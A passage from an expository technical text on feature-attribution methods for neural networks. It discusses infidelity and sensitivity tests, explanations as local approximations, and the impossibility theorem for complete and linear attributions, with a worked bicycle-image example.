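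For images, Yeh and colleagues suggest removing squares instead of scattered pixels. They also measure sensitivity, the largest change in the map when the input moves by no more than a chosen distance. Minimising sensitivity alone makes little sense, because a map that is the same for every input has zero sensitivity but explains nothing. But if the gradient map in a disagreement has high sensitivity, a little noise in the image may change it a lot. They find that moderate smoothing usually lowers both sensitivity and infidelity.

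The sensitivity-n test of Ancona and colleagues correlates the predicted and actual drops from removing sets of n inputs. For the mask gradient on the bicycle's three regions, the correlation is almost exactly 1 when one region is removed and almost exactly −1 when two are removed. It reverses because removing both wheels has the smallest predicted drop but the largest actual drop. Three points are far too few for a reliable correlation, but the reversal shows why the test should use more than one value of n.

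The two measures can disagree. For example, doubling every value in a map leaves its correlation unchanged but can greatly increase its infidelity. Neither measure suits an optimised mask directly, because the mask's values don't predict how far the model's output will drop. They can test the gradient attribution, but testing the mask requires actually removing parts of the image.

### Explanations as local approximations

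Han and colleagues offer a general reason for disagreements. They treat an explanation as a simple function g fitted to the model f in a neighbourhood of the original input x₀:

g* = argmin over g of the average loss ℓ(f, g, x₀, ξ), with ξ drawn from the neighbourhood

Here ξ is a random change to the input. They prove that eight methods fit this description, all with a linear g:

| Method | Neighbourhood |
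|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Added noise, as its size shrinks to zero |
| SmoothGrad, C-LIME | Added noise of a fixed size |
| Gradient times input | The input multiplied by a factor just below 1 |
| Integrated Gradients | The input multiplied by any factor from 0 to 1 |
| Occlusion | One feature at a time |
| LIME, KernelSHAP | Random sets of features switched on or off, with different weightings |

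The gradient methods match slopes in these neighbourhoods, and the others match outputs. Grad-CAM and guided backprop don't fit the framework.

By the "no free lunch" theorem for explanations, however closely an explanation g matches a model f in one neighbourhood of inputs, there is always another where its largest error is at least d. Here d is the smallest worst-case error that any function as simple as g can achieve over all inputs. When f is linear, d is zero, so the theorem doesn't rule out an explanation that is accurate everywhere.

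The two wheels are an example of where such a limit comes from. If a map gives them the values a and b, its errors for the three removals are a − 0.6, b − 0.5 and 7.0 − a − b. These add up to 5.9 whatever a and b are, so at least one error must be about 1.97 or more. The theorem doesn't establish whether anybody cares about the neighbourhood where a map fails, but in this example people clearly would.

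Han and colleagues also tested explanations of a small network that predicted life expectancy from 20 features. They altered the features that each method ranked lowest and measured how much the prediction changed. As in the removal tests on images, the best methods depended on the test used. Occlusion, LIME, KernelSHAP, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input did best when the features were set to zero, while the plain gradient and SmoothGrad did best when noise was added to them.

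Their advice is less convincing for this purpose. They recommend the plain gradient and SmoothGrad for continuous data because these methods recover the weights of a linear model. The sky in the example shows that this advice suits questions about sensitivity better than questions about removal.

Optimised masks aren't among the eight methods. A mask search looks for one change with a large effect and a small penalty, rather than fitting a function to many changes. The result can be exactly right about that change without showing the effects of others. For example, we can't tell from the mask over both wheels whether blurring one would be enough.

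### What the impossibility theorem covers

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a stronger negative result about methods that are both complete and linear. A *complete* method's attributions add up to the change in output from a baseline. If a model's output is a sum of functions of single features, a *linear* method, in the paper's sense, gives each feature an attribution that depends only on that feature's function. Integrated Gradients and SHAP have both properties.

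The theorem is about using a feature's attribution to decide between two descriptions of how the model responds to a small change in that feature, such as "the output rises" and "the output stays the same". No decision rule based on the attribution is guaranteed to do better than guessing. For example, a rule that is guaranteed to detect a response with 80% probability can't be guaranteed to recognise the absence of one with more than 20% probability.

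Two functions of one feature show the idea, with the feature at 1 and a baseline of 0:

| Function | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Slope at 1 | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| min(1, 2x) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| max(0, 2x − 1) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

A complete method must give both functions an attribution of 1, although one is flat near x = 1 and the other is steep. The attribution depends on how the function changes over the whole range from the baseline to x = 1, so it can't show how steep the function is near x = 1.

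The theorem assumes that the feature can vary continuously around its present value, with part of the baseline outside the range of interest. It also assumes that the set of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with a function made of two linear pieces outside it. Reasonably sized ReLU networks meet this second condition. The theorem concerns what a user can guarantee without knowing more about the model, so it doesn't mean that Integrated Gradients is wrong half the time on real networks.

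Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also ran experiments, training ten networks on each of eight datasets and changing one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to guessing in almost all cases. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on the three image datasets every method performed close to guessing. The image results provide little evidence about regions, because each feature was a single pixel and one pixel rarely matters much.

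The theorem doesn't apply to optimised masks, which aren't complete because their values add up to an area rather than a change in output. The plain gradient isn't complete either, though Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it can be used to answer questions about sufficiently small changes. The theorem therefore applies to neither map in the bicycle example, but it would apply to an Integrated Gradients map used in place of the gradient map.

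Optimised masks fall outside the theorem, but they may still be unreliable. Bilodeau and colleagues mention Fong and Vedaldi's masks, and later ones such as I-GOS, among methods that do better in practice on many tasks, but say that nobody has proved when these methods can be trusted.

Repeated querying can guarantee a high probability of detecting a model's response to a feature. Suppose a limit on how fast the output can change ensures that any response worth detecting will show up in at least 10% of random changes to the feature. Then 22 queries will find it with a probability of about 90%, since 1 − 0.9²² is 0.90. The number of queries needed rises exponentially with the number of features, and is roughly 20,000 in one example with ten pixels. This is a good argument for testing a few regions, as in the last step of the procedure, rather than thousands of pixels.

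### Replies and later results

The theorem is about what an attribution method that satisfies completeness and linearity fails to reveal. Sarpong and Commey later summarised it too broadly, as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, even though Integrated Gradients satisfies both of these. The theorem's construction needs only two linear pieces outside the range of interest, although *Sum-of-Parts* presents the theorem as a result about models with many linear pieces.

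*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) argues that the plain gradient can be uninformative too. The paper calls an explanation informative if it reduces the complexity of the set of functions the model could be. It uses Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a set of functions can fit random labels. If the model could be any differentiable function, knowing its gradient at one point isn't informative, because functions with that gradient can still do almost anything elsewhere.

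The gradient becomes informative if we also know that the model's slopes and curvature are small, or that the explanation holds throughout a neighbourhood. Günther and colleagues work with tabular data and leave images to future work. Their result still supports measuring the model's output at points between the original and the masked image, because a gradient alone can't show how far its prediction holds. These measurements have a similar weakness, since the output could in principle change sharply between the measured points.

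Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) reply more directly to Bilodeau and colleagues in *Matryoshka Attribution*. Their method learns a mask over the internal components of a language model. It draws a different mask size at each training step to produce one ranking of all the components.

They give two reasons why the theorem doesn't apply. The first is that adding a constant to every score leaves the ranking unchanged, so the scores don't have to be complete. This isn't enough by itself, because a ranking from Integrated Gradients has the same property and can't contain more information than the attributions it came from. The second, which they consider more important, is that the method optimises the task directly, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommended. This reason also applies to a deletion mask, provided the task is to find a small region whose removal suppresses the class.

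Arora and colleagues also prove a close link between masks and gradients. Their search starts with equal scores, so every component has the same mask value. The first update is then the gradient at a partly masked input, multiplied by the difference between the original and replacement values. One step of plain gradient descent, averaged over mask sizes, gives a weighted form of Integrated Gradients. The mask can differ from that form only in later steps, when the components have different mask values. This result covers one method for language models, but it agrees with the earlier account of image masks.

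*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) concerns a different conflict, between maps from different models. It proves that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once when the features are strongly correlated. The proof relies on there being equally good models that use the features differently. If one network uses a bicycle's front wheel and a retrained copy uses the rear one, their maps should disagree, and forcing them to match would make at least one wrong.
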